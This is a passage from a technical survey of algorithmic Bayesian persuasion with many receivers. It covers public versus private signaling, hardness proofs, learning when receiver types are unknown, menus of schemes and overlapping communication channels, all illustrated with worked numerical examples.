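The sender can reach $2/k$ without any queries by recommending adoption to a random half of the receivers with probability $2/k$. With 4,096 receivers in 64 parts, this gives her about 3 percent of the optimum, and a billion queries would have less than a one in 200 million chance of finding a part. The gap remains when the good state is included, because Babichenko and Barman showed that the sender's problem can have these levels even if the good state is rare. If the good state has probability $1/k$, she gets at most about $3/k$ over both states, while the optimum is 1.

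This bound counts only queries, so it holds even if P = NP and the sender has unlimited computing power. But a demand oracle makes the same problem easy when there are at least three parts. If every receiver has price $k/(2n)$, a single part nets 1/2, while a set of $n/2$ receivers nets at most $1-k/4$, which is less because $k \ge 3$. The oracle therefore returns a part. The sender then raises the price of its members to 1 and queries again, and after $k$ queries she knows all the parts.

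### More than two actions

Dughmi's survey listed problems where receivers have more than two actions as open. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters*, extend the equivalence theorem to them, still without externalities. A voter who chooses among several candidates needs a persuasiveness constraint for each pair of candidates, since on hearing a recommendation for one he must not prefer any other. The dual then has a price for each pair, but in any given state the payments still add up voter by voter. The subroutine now has to maximize

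$$f(c)+\sum_r w_r(c_r),$$

where $c$ lists the choices $c_r$ of all the voters and $w_r$ gives a weight to each choice that voter $r$ can make. As before, the sender can compute her exact optimum in polynomial time if and only if she can solve this problem in polynomial time. The converse uses one state per action instead of two states. The sender's utility is zero in all but one of these states, so the class of objectives has to include the function that is always zero.

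Some voting rules can be handled with little more than the two-action methods. If the sender's candidate wins with at least $k$ votes, regardless of how the other votes are split, the sender loses nothing by telling each voter to vote either for her candidate or for the one he likes best in the true state. Each voter then has only two possible recommendations, and Castiglioni and colleagues solve the problem for any number of states with a linear program of polynomial size.

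Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most votes wins, and the sender can also gain by splitting the opposition. With nine voters and two candidates, her candidate needs five votes, but with three candidates, four are enough if the other five voters split three to two. Her objective therefore depends on how the votes divide among the rivals. For each possible number of votes $k$ for her candidate, the algorithm solves a standard network-flow problem to find the best assignment of voters in which no rival gets more than $k-1$ votes. It then compares these assignments with the best one that ignores who wins. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any number of candidates.

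For a general anonymous objective, the algorithm has to try every possible split of the voters, meaning how many take each action. Thirty voters can split in 31 ways between two actions, 46,376 ways among five and about 212 million ways among ten. For each split, the algorithm solves a flow problem to assign voters to actions. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of actions, but the exponent grows with that number. Castiglioni and colleagues call the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but that term usually means that the exponent does not depend on the parameter, which here is the number of actions.

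When the objective is supermodular and the receivers are identical, the problem reduces to persuading a single receiver, for any number of receivers and states. Arieli and colleagues consider a manager for whom one worker's extra effort is worth more when the others work hard. In each state, she does best to line up the workers' beliefs by sending the most optimistic messages together. If the workers are interchangeable, this means sending all of them the same message.

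## 2017–2023: one public message for all receivers

A manager with interchangeable workers and a supermodular objective loses nothing by sending everyone the same message. Other senders usually do lose something, but many have no alternative. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (Xu, 2019) points out that a private channel to every voter may cost too much, receivers may share what they hear, and telling people different things can seem unfair. Under a public scheme, all receivers hold the same belief about the state.

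### What a shared message costs

Dughmi and Xu measure the loss from using a public message with an example in which a founder needs one of $n$ identical investors to adopt. The good state has probability $1/(n+1)$, and each investor gains 1 from adopting in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, so each has a persuasion level of $1/n$. As in the earlier example with $n$ investors, the founder always succeeds with private messages. With a public message, the investors either all adopt or all decline. They can adopt whenever the state is good, which has probability $1/(n+1)$, and in bad states with a total probability of up to $1/(n+1)$. The founder therefore succeeds with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, which is 2 percent with 99 investors.

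For monotone submodular objectives with $f(\emptyset)=0$, the loss cannot get much worse than this. Submodularity implies that $f(S)$ is at most the sum of $f(\{i\})$ over the members of $S$, so the private optimum is at most the sum, over all $n$ receivers, of what the sender could earn from each one alone. At least one receiver accounts for $1/n$ or more of that sum. The sender can broadcast the scheme she would use for him alone, and because $f$ is monotone, she loses nothing if other receivers respond to it too. A public scheme can therefore always earn at least $1/n$ of the private optimum.

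In the three-receiver example, let $p$ be the shared belief that the product is good. A receiver who gains $g$ from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one adopts if $pg\ge 1-p$, or equivalently $p\ge 1/(1+g)$. The gains of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 give thresholds of 0.455, 0.556 and 0.714. The prior is 1/3, so nobody adopts without further information. The sender does best with two messages. One reveals that the product is bad, and the other raises the belief exactly to one of the thresholds, $t$. Beliefs must average to the prior, so the second message is sent with probability $(1/3)/t$. Raising the belief above $t$ but short of the next threshold would lower this probability without adding adopters.

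| Belief after the favorable message | Probability of that message | Adopters | Expected adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.455 | 0.733 | 1 | 0.733 |
| 0.556 | 0.600 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.714 | 0.467 | 3 | **1.4** |

The last row gives the shop's best public result, 1.4 sales. Its private optimum of 1.8 is the sum of the second column, because private messages bring each customer to his own threshold. The second column also gives the best public results for the other senders. The founder finds an investor with probability 0.733, compared with 1 under private messages. The lobbyist wins her majority with probability 0.6 rather than 0.733, and the developer who needs unanimity succeeds with probability 0.467 either way.

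The shop cannot simply publish the recommendations from a private scheme. Under the nested scheme, all three receivers hear "adopt" when the product is good, but when it is bad, sometimes only receiver 1 does. If receiver 1 could see that the others had heard "decline", he would know that the product was bad.

With two states, the sender can find her best public scheme quickly for any monotone objective. The belief is a single number, and each receiver switches between declining and adopting at one threshold. She only has to evaluate $f$ for the group of adopters at each threshold and in each interval between thresholds, then take the lowest concave curve above these values. This works even for submodular objectives, where finding the best private scheme is NP-hard.

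The best public scheme is still easy to compute with more states if the receivers rank in the same order in every state, meaning that receiver 1 gains at least as much from adopting as receiver 2, receiver 2 at least as much as receiver 3, and so on. After any public message, the adopters are then the first $k$ receivers for some $k$. Only $n+1$ groups are possible, so a small linear program finds the best scheme. The product that can be good, mediocre or bad is one such case, because its three customers differ only in how much they like a good product. The shop's best public scheme recommends the product to everyone whenever it is good and 80 percent of the time when it is mediocre. It sells 1.8 units on average, compared with 2.27 with private messages. The problem becomes hard when receivers disagree about which states are good.

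### Choosing among beliefs

The linear program for public schemes uses the same variables $\varphi(\theta,S)$ as the private one, but Xu writes a separate persuasiveness constraint for each set:

$$\sum_{\theta}\lambda(\theta)\,\varphi(\theta,S)\,u_i(\theta)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every set } S \text{ and every receiver } i\in S .$$

In the private program, receiver $i$ knows only that he belongs to the recommended set, so his constraint totals this sum over all the sets that contain him. With a public message he sees the whole set, so he has a separate constraint for each of those sets. For 30 receivers, this gives about 16 billion constraints instead of 30. The dual program therefore has about 16 billion variables, and the ellipsoid method no longer helps because its running time grows with the number of variables.

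In *On the Hardness of Signaling*, Dughmi (2014) treats a public scheme as a set of beliefs that average to the prior, as in the one-receiver case, and shows that some optimal scheme uses at most one more message than there are states. As with private messages, the hard part is finding such a scheme.

Earlier hardness results for public messages concerned auctions, and Dughmi gave the first ones for two-player zero-sum games. He showed that a sender who wants to help one of the players cannot compute her best scheme in polynomial time if it is hard to find a large group of mutually linked vertices hidden in a random graph (the *planted clique* problem). Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2015), in *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling*, found a general way to approximate public schemes by searching through simple beliefs. Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Hardness Results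 for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, proved that an FPTAS for zero-sum games is NP-hard and that a PTAS is impossible if planted clique is hard. They also proved that in traffic networks with linear delays it is NP-hard to beat the factor of 4/3 that full disclosure guarantees. Rubinstein (2015), in *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, showed that getting within a small constant of the optimum in a zero-sum game takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps if the satisfiability problem 3SAT takes exponential time (the *exponential time hypothesis*), which matches the running time of an algorithm of Cheng, Cheung and colleagues.

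These results were for zero-sum games, in which players affect each other's payoffs. They left open whether public messages are still hard to design when each receiver's payoff does not depend on what the others do.

### Adopters as independent sets

Dughmi and Xu proved that they are, even for a sender who only wants as many adopters as possible. Their proof turns any graph with $n$ vertices into a persuasion problem with one receiver and one state per vertex, where all states are equally likely. A receiver gains 1/2 from adopting if the state is his own vertex. He loses 1 if it is a neighboring vertex and $1/(4n)$ if it is any other vertex. The sender's utility is the fraction of receivers who adopt.

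After any public message, the adopters form an *independent set*, a set of vertices with no two linked. Suppose that neighbors $i$ and $j$ both adopt when the belief gives their vertices probabilities $x_i$ and $x_j$. Receiver $i$ adopts only if his expected gain covers his expected loss, so $x_i/2\ge x_j$, and likewise $x_j/2\ge x_i$. Both inequalities can hold only if $x_i=x_j=0$. But then neither receiver can gain from adopting, and each expects to lose at least $1/(4n)$, so both decline.

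If the sender can color the graph so that neighbors always differ, she can announce the color of the true vertex. Each receiver with that color then knows that the state is not a neighbor of his. In a class of $s$ vertices, he expects to gain

$$\frac1s\Big(\frac12-\frac{s-1}{4n}\Big)\;>\;0 ,$$

so the whole class adopts. Take a ring of six vertices, colored alternately red and blue. Whichever color she announces, three receivers adopt, and no public scheme does better, because no independent set in the ring has more than three members. With private messages she could persuade each receiver on his own. He would always adopt at his own vertex and at the three that are neither his own nor a neighbor's. That leaves 0.375 of his tolerance for the two neighboring ones. On average 73 percent of the receivers would adopt, instead of 50. The private optimum is also easy to compute for a graph of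 any size, because the objective is additive.

The public optimum is hard to compute, and the proof needs graph coloring. An earlier proof by Cheng and colleagues used the problem of finding a large independent set, which shows only that the best single belief is hard to find. The sender may be able to induce that belief only rarely, and her scheme has to account for every state. Color classes meet this requirement because together they include every vertex of the graph.

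Khot and Saket had shown in 2012 that, for any positive integer $k$ and any number of colors $q \ge 2^k+1$, it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of graph. In the first kind, $q$ colors suffice for nearly all the vertices, with color classes of equal size. In the second, every independent set contains less than a fraction $1/q^{k+1}$ of the vertices. The sender can earn nearly $1/q$ on a graph of the first kind but less than $1/q^{k+1}$ on one of the second. An algorithm that guaranteed any constant fraction of the optimum, even one percent, could therefore tell the two apart for a large enough $k$. For $q=3$ and $k=1$, the two payoffs are nearly 1/3 and less than 1/9, so guaranteeing an additive error of at most 1/9 is also NP-hard, and there is no additive PTAS unless P = NP.

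*Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) uses the 1/9 bound to prove that computing one sender's best response to the other senders is NP-hard. The proof replaces the many receivers with a single receiver who has many actions. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) notes that the proof therefore does not cover a receiver with two actions, for whom the question remains open.

### A fixed number of states

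The hard instances have as many states as receivers. If the number of states $d$ is fixed, Xu finds the exact optimum in time polynomial in $n^d$ for any objective, including objectives that are themselves hard to maximize.

His algorithm uses the fact that each receiver adopts only on one side of a flat boundary in the space of beliefs. With three states, the beliefs form a triangle and each boundary is a line. Thirty lines cut the triangle into at most 466 regions, and within a region the same receivers always adopt. So at most 466 of the billion sets of receivers can arise, apart from ties on the boundaries. The algorithm adds the boundaries one at a time, checks which regions each one cuts, and then solves the linear program with only the sets that belong to some region. For a fixed number of states, the maximum number of regions is polynomial in the number of receivers, but the exponent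 grows with the number of states. With 30 receivers and ten states, the maximum is about 23 million.

The algorithm can fail when receivers are indifferent. Suppose two states are equally likely, and every receiver gains 1 from adopting in one and loses 1 in the other. Without any information, all the receivers are indifferent, and since the model breaks ties in the sender's favor, she can have any group adopt. Finding her best scheme then amounts to maximizing $f$ over all sets. To exclude such cases, Xu requires the payoff vectors of any $d$ receivers to be linearly independent. He calls this a minor requirement because adding a little random noise to the payoffs satisfies it with probability 1. But round-number payoffs can easily violate it. With the three-grade product, for example, receiver 2's payoffs are exactly the average of those of receivers 1 and 3.

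A sender with a monotone objective does not need the condition, because she wants every indifferent receiver to adopt and so never has to choose among tied groups. But she must also check the edges and corners where regions meet, because two receivers with opposite tastes may both adopt only at the one belief that leaves them both indifferent. For a fixed number of states, the number of edges and corners is also polynomial.

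### Receivers who tolerate small losses

When there are many states, progress is possible if receivers follow any advice that lowers their payoff by at most ε, with payoffs between −1 and 1. This relaxation undermines the coloring proof, which relies on losses as small as $1/(4n)$. For monotone submodular objectives that do not depend on the state, Xu gives a bi-criteria PTAS under this relaxation that earns at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best exactly persuasive payoff.

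The algorithm considers only beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/K$, where

$$K=\frac{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At each of these beliefs, it has a receiver adopt if the receiver would lose at most ε by doing so. A linear program then finds the best distribution over these beliefs that averages to the prior.

These simple beliefs are enough because the sender can replace any belief in her best scheme with random approximations to it. She draws $K$ states from the belief and uses their frequencies as a new belief, which on average equals the old one. For each receiver, the chance that his expected payoff changes by more than ε is at most ε. Each receiver who should adopt under the old belief therefore stops adopting with probability at most ε, although several may stop together.

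Xu proves that a monotone submodular objective loses at most a fraction ε of its value in this way, however the errors are correlated. The proof reuses the nested sets from the supermodular case, which maximize the expected value of a supermodular function but minimize that of a submodular one. The worst case is therefore the one in which the errors are nested. In that case, everyone is present whenever the receiver most likely to drop out is present, which happens with probability at least 1 − ε. For submodular objectives that are not monotone, the algorithm guarantees only $\tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)$ of the optimum. Neither bound covers the developer who needs all $n$ owners. If the owners drop out on different occasions, her success rate can fall by $n\varepsilon$.

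For ε = 0.1, $K$ is 600. The scheme must then consider 180,901 beliefs with three states and about $3\times10^{19}$ with ten, and the latter is far more than the 23 million regions of the exact method for 30 receivers. The scheme runs in polynomial time for fixed ε, but its importance is theoretical.

Two further results by Xu show its limits. If the tolerance shrinks to $1/(4n)$, guaranteeing any constant fraction of the optimum is NP-hard again, even when the sender's objective is the number of adopters, so there is no bi-criteria FPTAS unless P = NP. With private messages, achieving a bi-criteria PTAS guarantee for submodular objectives is NP-hard even for two states. There the tolerance raises each persuasion level only slightly, so the optimum changes by a small factor and correlating the recommendations stays as hard as before. The public problem is therefore easier when the sender's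 objective is submodular and the receivers are tolerant.

### Any objective, in quasi-polynomial time

Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, drop the restrictions on the objective and on the number of actions. The sender only needs a fast way to pick the best actions for receivers who are nearly indifferent, which is trivial for a monotone objective. Their algorithm comes within any chosen factor of the optimum, and receivers lose at most ε. It takes *quasi-polynomial* time, about $n^{\log n}$ steps for an input of size $n$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For $n=1{,}024$, with the logarithm to base 2, this is $2^{100}$ steps, compared with $2^n = 2^{1024}$.

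The logarithm comes from the number of states the sender has to sample. If the objective can collapse when a single receiver errs, she needs a sample that is accurate for every receiver and every action at once. The chance of misjudging any one payoff shrinks exponentially with the sample size, so to keep the total chance of an error small over $n$ receivers, she needs a sample that grows with $\log n$. Castiglioni and colleagues use

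$$k=\frac{32\log(4n\rho/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $\rho$ is the largest number of actions any receiver has and $\delta$ is the fraction of her payoff that the sender is willing to give up. With two actions and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is about 24,900 for 30 receivers and 39,600 for 3,000. The number of candidate beliefs is at most the number of states raised to the power $k$, which puts $\log n$ in the exponent.

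If the sender's utility depends on the state, another danger is that the inaccurate samples might be concentrated in the states that matter most to her. The proof rules this out by showing that in every state, accurate samples have at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the probability.

Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can do substantially better. Castiglioni and colleagues prove this for a lobbyist whose candidate needs a given number of votes against one rival. They turn a logical formula into an election that the lobbyist wins with certainty if the formula is satisfiable. If it isn't, no public message wins her enough votes, even from voters who tolerate a loss of ε. Any algorithm with a positive guarantee would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. A formula with about $m^2$ variables becomes an election of size $N\approx2^m$, and under the hypothesis solving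 the formula takes about $2^{m^2}$ steps, which is $N^{\log N}$.

The voters' preferences encode the formula so that some belief wins the election exactly when the formula is satisfiable. As in the coloring proof, one such belief is not enough, so the full construction adds many scrambled copies of it that together average to the prior. Every message the lobbyist sends can then be a winning one.

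A lobbyist who wants to maximize the expected number of votes, rather than the probability of winning, has an easier problem because a few wrong votes reduce that number only slightly. Cheng and colleagues had already given a bi-criteria PTAS for this objective. They gave one for the probability of winning too, but it also relaxes the number of votes required.

Xu defines the tolerance by a formula that multiplies a receiver's loss by the probability of the message, as do Castiglioni and colleagues. Taken literally, this condition would rule out almost nothing. The sender could always recommend adoption to everyone except one receiver picked at random, and with many receivers each of these messages would be so rare that its weighted loss stayed below ε. The proofs in both papers use the loss a receiver expects after seeing the message, which is the sensible condition.

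### Accepting the advice as a package

Xu also considers receivers who decide once, before any message arrives, whether to follow every recommendation or to ignore them all and act on the prior. Economists call the corresponding solution a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. He has in mind software such as a navigation app, which a user either adopts or abandons.

The only constraint for each receiver is then that following all the advice must be at least as good for him as his best action without any information. With two actions, this is equivalent to the two constraints of a private scheme, one for the advice to adopt and one for the advice to decline. The sender therefore earns as much in public as she could in private, and the shop with three customers again makes 1.8 sales. Xu proves that finding the best scheme is again equivalent to maximizing the objective minus a linear function, now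 without assuming monotonicity. The same classes of objective are therefore easy or hard as for private schemes.

This works only if receivers follow the advice even when they would rather not. Receiver 1 sees from the public recommendation that only he is told to buy, and he knows that the product is bad. A customer signed up for automatic purchases will get it anyway, but one who still has to place the order won't buy it.

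## 2021–2022: receivers whose preferences the sender does not know

Every algorithm so far takes the receivers' payoffs as input, but a shop or a campaign usually has only a rough idea of them. Game theorists model this by giving each receiver a *type* that determines his payoffs and that only he knows. The sender knows which types are possible, and perhaps how likely they are.

### One scheme for several types

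Castiglioni's *Reducing the Gap Between Theory and Applications in Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) adds a second kind of judge to the prosecutor's problem. The ordinary judge still convicts at a belief of 1/2 or more. The strict judge also loses 1 whenever he acquits a guilty defendant, which lowers his threshold to 1/3. If the prosecutor knew the judge was strict, she could use a weaker test that returns "guilty" for 6/7 of innocent defendants, and she would win 90 percent of the time. The ordinary judge would acquit everyone under this test. If the judge is strict with probability $q$, the weaker test wins with probability $0.9q$, while the original test wins with probability 0.6 against either judge. She should therefore switch to the weaker test only if $q$ exceeds 2/3.

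A sender who does not know a receiver's type must use the same messages for all his possible types, just as a public sender must use the same messages for all receivers. If he has $m$ equally likely types and the sender earns 1 when he adopts, her expected payoff equals the expected fraction of adopters when she sends the same messages publicly to $m$ receivers, one of each type. Dughmi and Xu's coloring proof therefore applies, so with many types and many states, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum, even for a single receiver.

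Castiglioni proves a stronger result for a receiver with three actions. Each of the receiver's types corresponds to a linear equation, and a type takes the action the sender wants only if the receiver's belief solves that equation exactly. It is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment of zeros and ones solves nearly all the equations from systems where no assignment of any values solves more than a tiny fraction. The sender's best payoff is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

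For this reason, work on many receivers usually assumes that each has a small, fixed number of types. The sender's message to a receiver then specifies which types should adopt. With two types, the sender can recommend adoption to both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each type checks the advice against his own payoffs. Thirty receivers with two types each have about a billion possible combinations of types, or *type profiles*, and the sender must use the same scheme for all of them.

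### Learning from repeated rounds

*Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who does not know how likely each type profile is. She plays $T$ rounds with receivers who each have two actions and do not affect one another. An adversary fixes the sequence of profiles $k^1,\dots,k^T$ before the first round. In each round she commits to a scheme $\varphi^t$, observes the state, sends private messages, and then learns the receivers' types.

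They compare her total with what the best single scheme would have earned if she had known the whole sequence. Let $f(\varphi,k)$ be her expected payoff from scheme $\varphi$ against profile $k$. Her *α-regret* is

$$R_\alpha=\alpha\,\max_{\varphi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\varphi,k^t)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\varphi^t,k^t).$$

An algorithm has *no α-regret* if this quantity grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Ordinary regret is the case α = 1. If the best fixed scheme would have earned 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, an algorithm with no (1 − 1/e)-regret earns at least about 5,057, minus a term that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

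Castiglioni and colleagues show that unknown types reverse the order of difficulty, making supermodular and anonymous objectives harder than submodular ones. For submodular objectives, there is still a polynomial-time no-(1 − 1/e)-regret algorithm. For supermodular or anonymous ones, there is no polynomial-time no-α-regret algorithm for any constant α above 0, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. A sender who knows the distribution of type profiles could run such an algorithm on profiles drawn at random from it to find a good scheme for that distribution, which is NP-hard.

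### How types break the easy cases

When the sender does not know the receivers' types, it can matter which receivers she persuades, even if her objective is anonymous. Suppose the four opinion leaders from the marketer's problem are now possible investors, and the founder needs one of them. A leader has a persuasion level of 1/3 if he is interested; otherwise he never invests. In each round, one of the four followers is drawn at random, and only the two leaders that this follower listens to are interested. The founder succeeds in the bad state exactly when at least one of those two hears "adopt". Her success rate is the marketer's payoff divided by four, so it is at most 2/3.

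In this way, every instance of the marketer's problem becomes a founder's problem with two types per receiver. So the founder, who had an exact solution when she knew her investors' preferences, now faces the marketer's limit of 1 − 1/e.

The problem is harder for a sender who needs two adopters. Castiglioni and colleagues start from the *label cover* problem. Its input is a small set of labels and a graph whose vertices are divided into a left and a right side. Each edge has a rule that gives the label its right end must have for each possible label on its left end. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some labeling satisfies every edge from graphs in which no labeling satisfies more than a tiny fraction ε of the edges.

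Each vertex becomes a receiver and each label becomes a type, with one extra type that never adopts. Each label also has its own state, and a separate main state has nearly all the probability. A type gains 1/2 from adopting in the state of his own label, loses 1 in the state of any other label, and loses a tiny amount in the main state. No message can persuade two types of the same receiver, because each would need his own label's state to be at least twice as likely as the other's. Any message a receiver gets in the main state therefore persuades at most one of his types, which amounts to giving his vertex that type's label.

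A random draw then determines an edge and a label for its left end. The receiver on the left has the type of that label, the receiver on the right has the type that the edge's rule requires, and everyone else has the type that never adopts. The sender earns 1 if at least two receivers adopt. Apart from the rare states, she succeeds only if her messages gave both ends the labels that match their types, so those labels must satisfy the edge's rule. With $L$ labels, she succeeds with probability close to $1/L$ if some labeling satisfies every edge, and at most $2\varepsilon/L$ if every labeling fails on nearly all edges. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as desired, guaranteeing any constant fraction of the optimum is NP-hard.

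The same proof covers a sender who earns 1 for every adopter after the first, which is a supermodular objective. If she knew the receivers' preferences, she would nest her recommendations, but here a message that persuades one type of a receiver prevents her from persuading another. The number of labels, and hence of types, grows as the target fraction shrinks, so the theorem does not rule out some fixed guarantee when every receiver has only two types.

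Submodular objectives can still be handled because an average of submodular functions is submodular, so the value of the sender's messages, averaged over the type profiles, still has diminishing returns. She must choose one message per receiver, which is a partition matroid constraint, as in the slot method. The ellipsoid method's subroutine now has to maximize this average plus a weight, possibly negative, for each chosen message. Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward had published a suitable algorithm in 2017. It loses a fraction 1/e of the submodular part and almost nothing on the weights.

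The learning algorithm keeps a target payoff for each type profile that has occurred so far. After each round it raises the target for the latest profile by $1/\sqrt T$, then looks for a scheme whose payoffs come close to the targets. If $E$ different profiles occur, its (1 − 1/e)-regret is at most $\sqrt T\,(1+E/2)$. With 20 profiles and a million rounds, the bound is 0.011 per round. But if every round has a new profile, the bound exceeds $T$ and guarantees nothing. Castiglioni and colleagues expect receivers' types to be highly correlated in many applications, so that few profiles occur.

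### A menu of schemes

*Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, by Castiglioni and colleagues, avoided the impossibility in 2022 by having the receivers report their types before the sender commits to a joint scheme. The sender again knows the probability of each type profile. She publishes a menu for each receiver, with one scheme per type, and each scheme gives only the probabilities of that receiver's own messages. After every receiver reports a type, she commits to a joint scheme that matches the individual schemes they selected. She then observes the state and sends the messages. The receivers can choose before they know the joint scheme because no receiver's payoff depends on what the others hear.

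Let $u_i^k(\theta)$ be what receiver $i$ gains from adopting in state $\theta$ if his type is $k$, and let $x_i^k(\theta)$ be the probability that the scheme for type $k$ tells him to adopt. He reports honestly if, for every other type $k'$,

$$\sum_\theta\lambda(\theta)u_i^k(\theta)x_i^k(\theta)\;\ge\;\max\Big\{0,\sum_\theta\lambda(\theta)u_i^k(\theta)x_i^{k'}(\theta)\Big\}+\max\Big\{0,\sum_\theta\lambda(\theta)u_i^k(\theta)\big(1-x_i^{k'}(\theta)\big)\Big\}.$$

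The left side is his payoff from the scheme meant for him. The right side is his payoff if he claims to be of type $k'$ and then takes his best action after each message, even if it is the opposite of the advice. A linear program can handle each maximum with an extra variable constrained to be at least as large as both alternatives.

The menu makes the program smaller because each scheme addresses a single type and needs only two messages, "adopt" and "decline". The sender can merge any other messages into these two, as she can for a single receiver whose payoffs she knows. Merging gives a receiver who lies about his type no extra information, so lying becomes no more attractive. With ten types, a single scheme for everyone may need 1,024 messages per receiver, while the menu needs ten schemes with two messages each. The number of types therefore no longer has to be fixed.

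The sender also learns the profile from the reports, so she can correlate her recommendations exactly as she would with known preferences. Her payoff in each state is again the concave closure of $f_\theta$ at the probabilities that the receivers selected. The ellipsoid method therefore works with the same subroutine as before, which gives exact polynomial-time solutions for supermodular and anonymous objectives. For submodular objectives, continuous greedy achieves $(1-1/e)\,\text{OPT}-\varepsilon$.

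| Objective | Known preferences | Unknown types, one scheme | Unknown types, menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Exact | Exact, for a fixed number of types | Exact |
| Supermodular | Exact | No constant fraction | Exact |
| Anonymous | Exact | No constant fraction | Exact |
| Submodular | 1 − 1/e | 1 − 1/e | 1 − 1/e |

(Additive objectives stay easy under a single scheme because the sender can solve a small linear program for each receiver separately.)

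A menu never gives the sender a lower payoff than a single scheme, since the sender can offer everyone the same one, but sometimes the payoff is no higher. The strict judge would choose the original test over the weaker one, because it gives him more information. The prosecutor could get him to accept the weaker test only by giving the ordinary judge less information, and her best payoff remains the larger of 0.6 and $0.9q$.

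In other cases the gain is large. Suppose an app is tuned for Macs with probability 0.1, tuned for Windows with probability 0.1, plain with probability 0.7 and defective with probability 0.1. A customer is equally likely to be a Mac user or a Windows user. A Mac user gains 7 from an app tuned for Macs, and loses 1 from a plain one, 7 from a defective one and 8 from one tuned for Windows. A Windows user has the mirror-image payoffs. No message can persuade both types, so a single scheme sells at most half the time. The menu offers a Mac scheme, which recommends the app unless it is defective or tuned for Windows, and a corresponding Windows scheme. Each type buys 80 percent of the time, as often as if the seller knew the customer's type. A Mac user gains nothing from choosing the Windows scheme, because after its "decline" message the app is equally likely to be tuned for Macs or defective,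 and the possible gain of 7 and loss of 7 cancel.

*Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) brought the menu into the repeated setting. For supermodular and anonymous objectives, its polynomial-time algorithm has ordinary regret (α = 1) of at most $nd|A|\sqrt{mT}$, where $d$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $m$ the number of types per receiver. The bound does not depend on how many type profiles occur, but it is still loose. For 30 receivers with two types, two states and two actions, it takes a hundred million rounds to fall to 0.017 per round. The paper does not cover submodular objectives.

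### What the menu requires

The sender needs a way to collect the receivers' choices before she learns the state, and she has to keep her commitment through this additional step. The receivers don't have to describe their preferences because, as Bernasconi and colleagues note, each can pick a scheme from the menu.

To compute the menu, the sender also needs the list of possible types, their payoffs and the probability of each profile. The running time is polynomial in the number of profiles that can occur, which is again about a billion if 30 receivers independently have one of two types. Castiglioni and colleagues leave open the case where she has only samples from the distribution.

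The Mac user in the example expects exactly 0 from either scheme, so he chooses the one meant for him only because the model breaks ties in the sender's favor. The seller can give him a strict reason to choose it by recommending plain apps almost always instead of always, but she then loses a few sales. A customer who deals with her repeatedly may have a further reason to lie, because she could use his report against him later. The repeated model rules this out by assuming that every receiver considers only the current round.

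Finally, each customer must see only the messages of the scheme he chose. If a Mac user and a Windows user share their messages and both were told to adopt, they learn that the app is plain, and neither buys it. The Mac user then buys only when his scheme recommends the app and the other does not, so he buys 10 percent of the time instead of 80.

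## 2021–2026: channels between private and public

The two app customers who compare messages each see more than the seller intended, but less than a public announcement would show them. Many real channels also fall between private and public. A manager may read what his staff read, and a voter may follow some of a politician's media outlets but not others.

### Overlapping channels

*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses a table of zeros and ones, called a *communication structure*, to show which receivers see which channels. The table has a row for each receiver and a column for each channel, and an entry is 1 if the receiver sees the channel. A public scheme has a single column of ones, and a private scheme has a separate column for each receiver.

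They ask when one structure is at least as good for the sender as another, meaning that her best payoff is at least as high for every prior and all payoffs. The answer depends only on which receivers *dominate* which others, where a receiver dominates another if he sees every channel that the other sees. One structure is at least as good as another exactly when each of its dominating pairs is also a dominating pair in the other. Private messages are best because they create no such pairs, and a public message is worst. *Games with information constraints* (Galperti and Perego, 2025) studies information that spills over a network, and an earlier version already contained an analogous result.

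Dominating pairs hurt the sender because she can't tell one receiver that the state is bad and keep it from another who reads all his messages. Less obviously, nothing else hurts her. Suppose receiver 1 sees channels A and B, receiver 2 sees B and C, and receiver 3 sees A and C. Every channel has two readers, but no receiver dominates another. To send receiver 1 a private yes or no, the sender flips a coin and posts the result on B. On A she posts the true answer if the coin came up heads and the opposite answer if tails. Receiver 1 sees both channels and can decode the answer. Receiver 2 sees only the coin, and receiver 3 sees a yes or a no, each equally likely whatever the true answer is. The sender can send private answers to the other two receivers in the same way, using new coins. Cryptographers call this technique *secret sharing*.

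The sender therefore needs far fewer channels than receivers. Seven channels are enough to send private messages to 30 people, because there are 35 ways to choose three of the seven and each person can get a different set. For a million people, 23 are enough. Babichenko and colleagues prove that these numbers are the smallest possible.

This result also explains why receivers who talk to each other more can be easier to persuade. In *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025) consider a company that needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. The software is good with probability 1/3, and each client adopts if he believes it is good with probability at least 1/2. Each client sees his own message and those of the clients he is linked to.

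| Links among the nine clients | Number of links | Company's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14/15 |
| Four pairs and one client alone | 4 | 8/9 |
| A circle | 9 | 14/15 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 36 | 2/3 |

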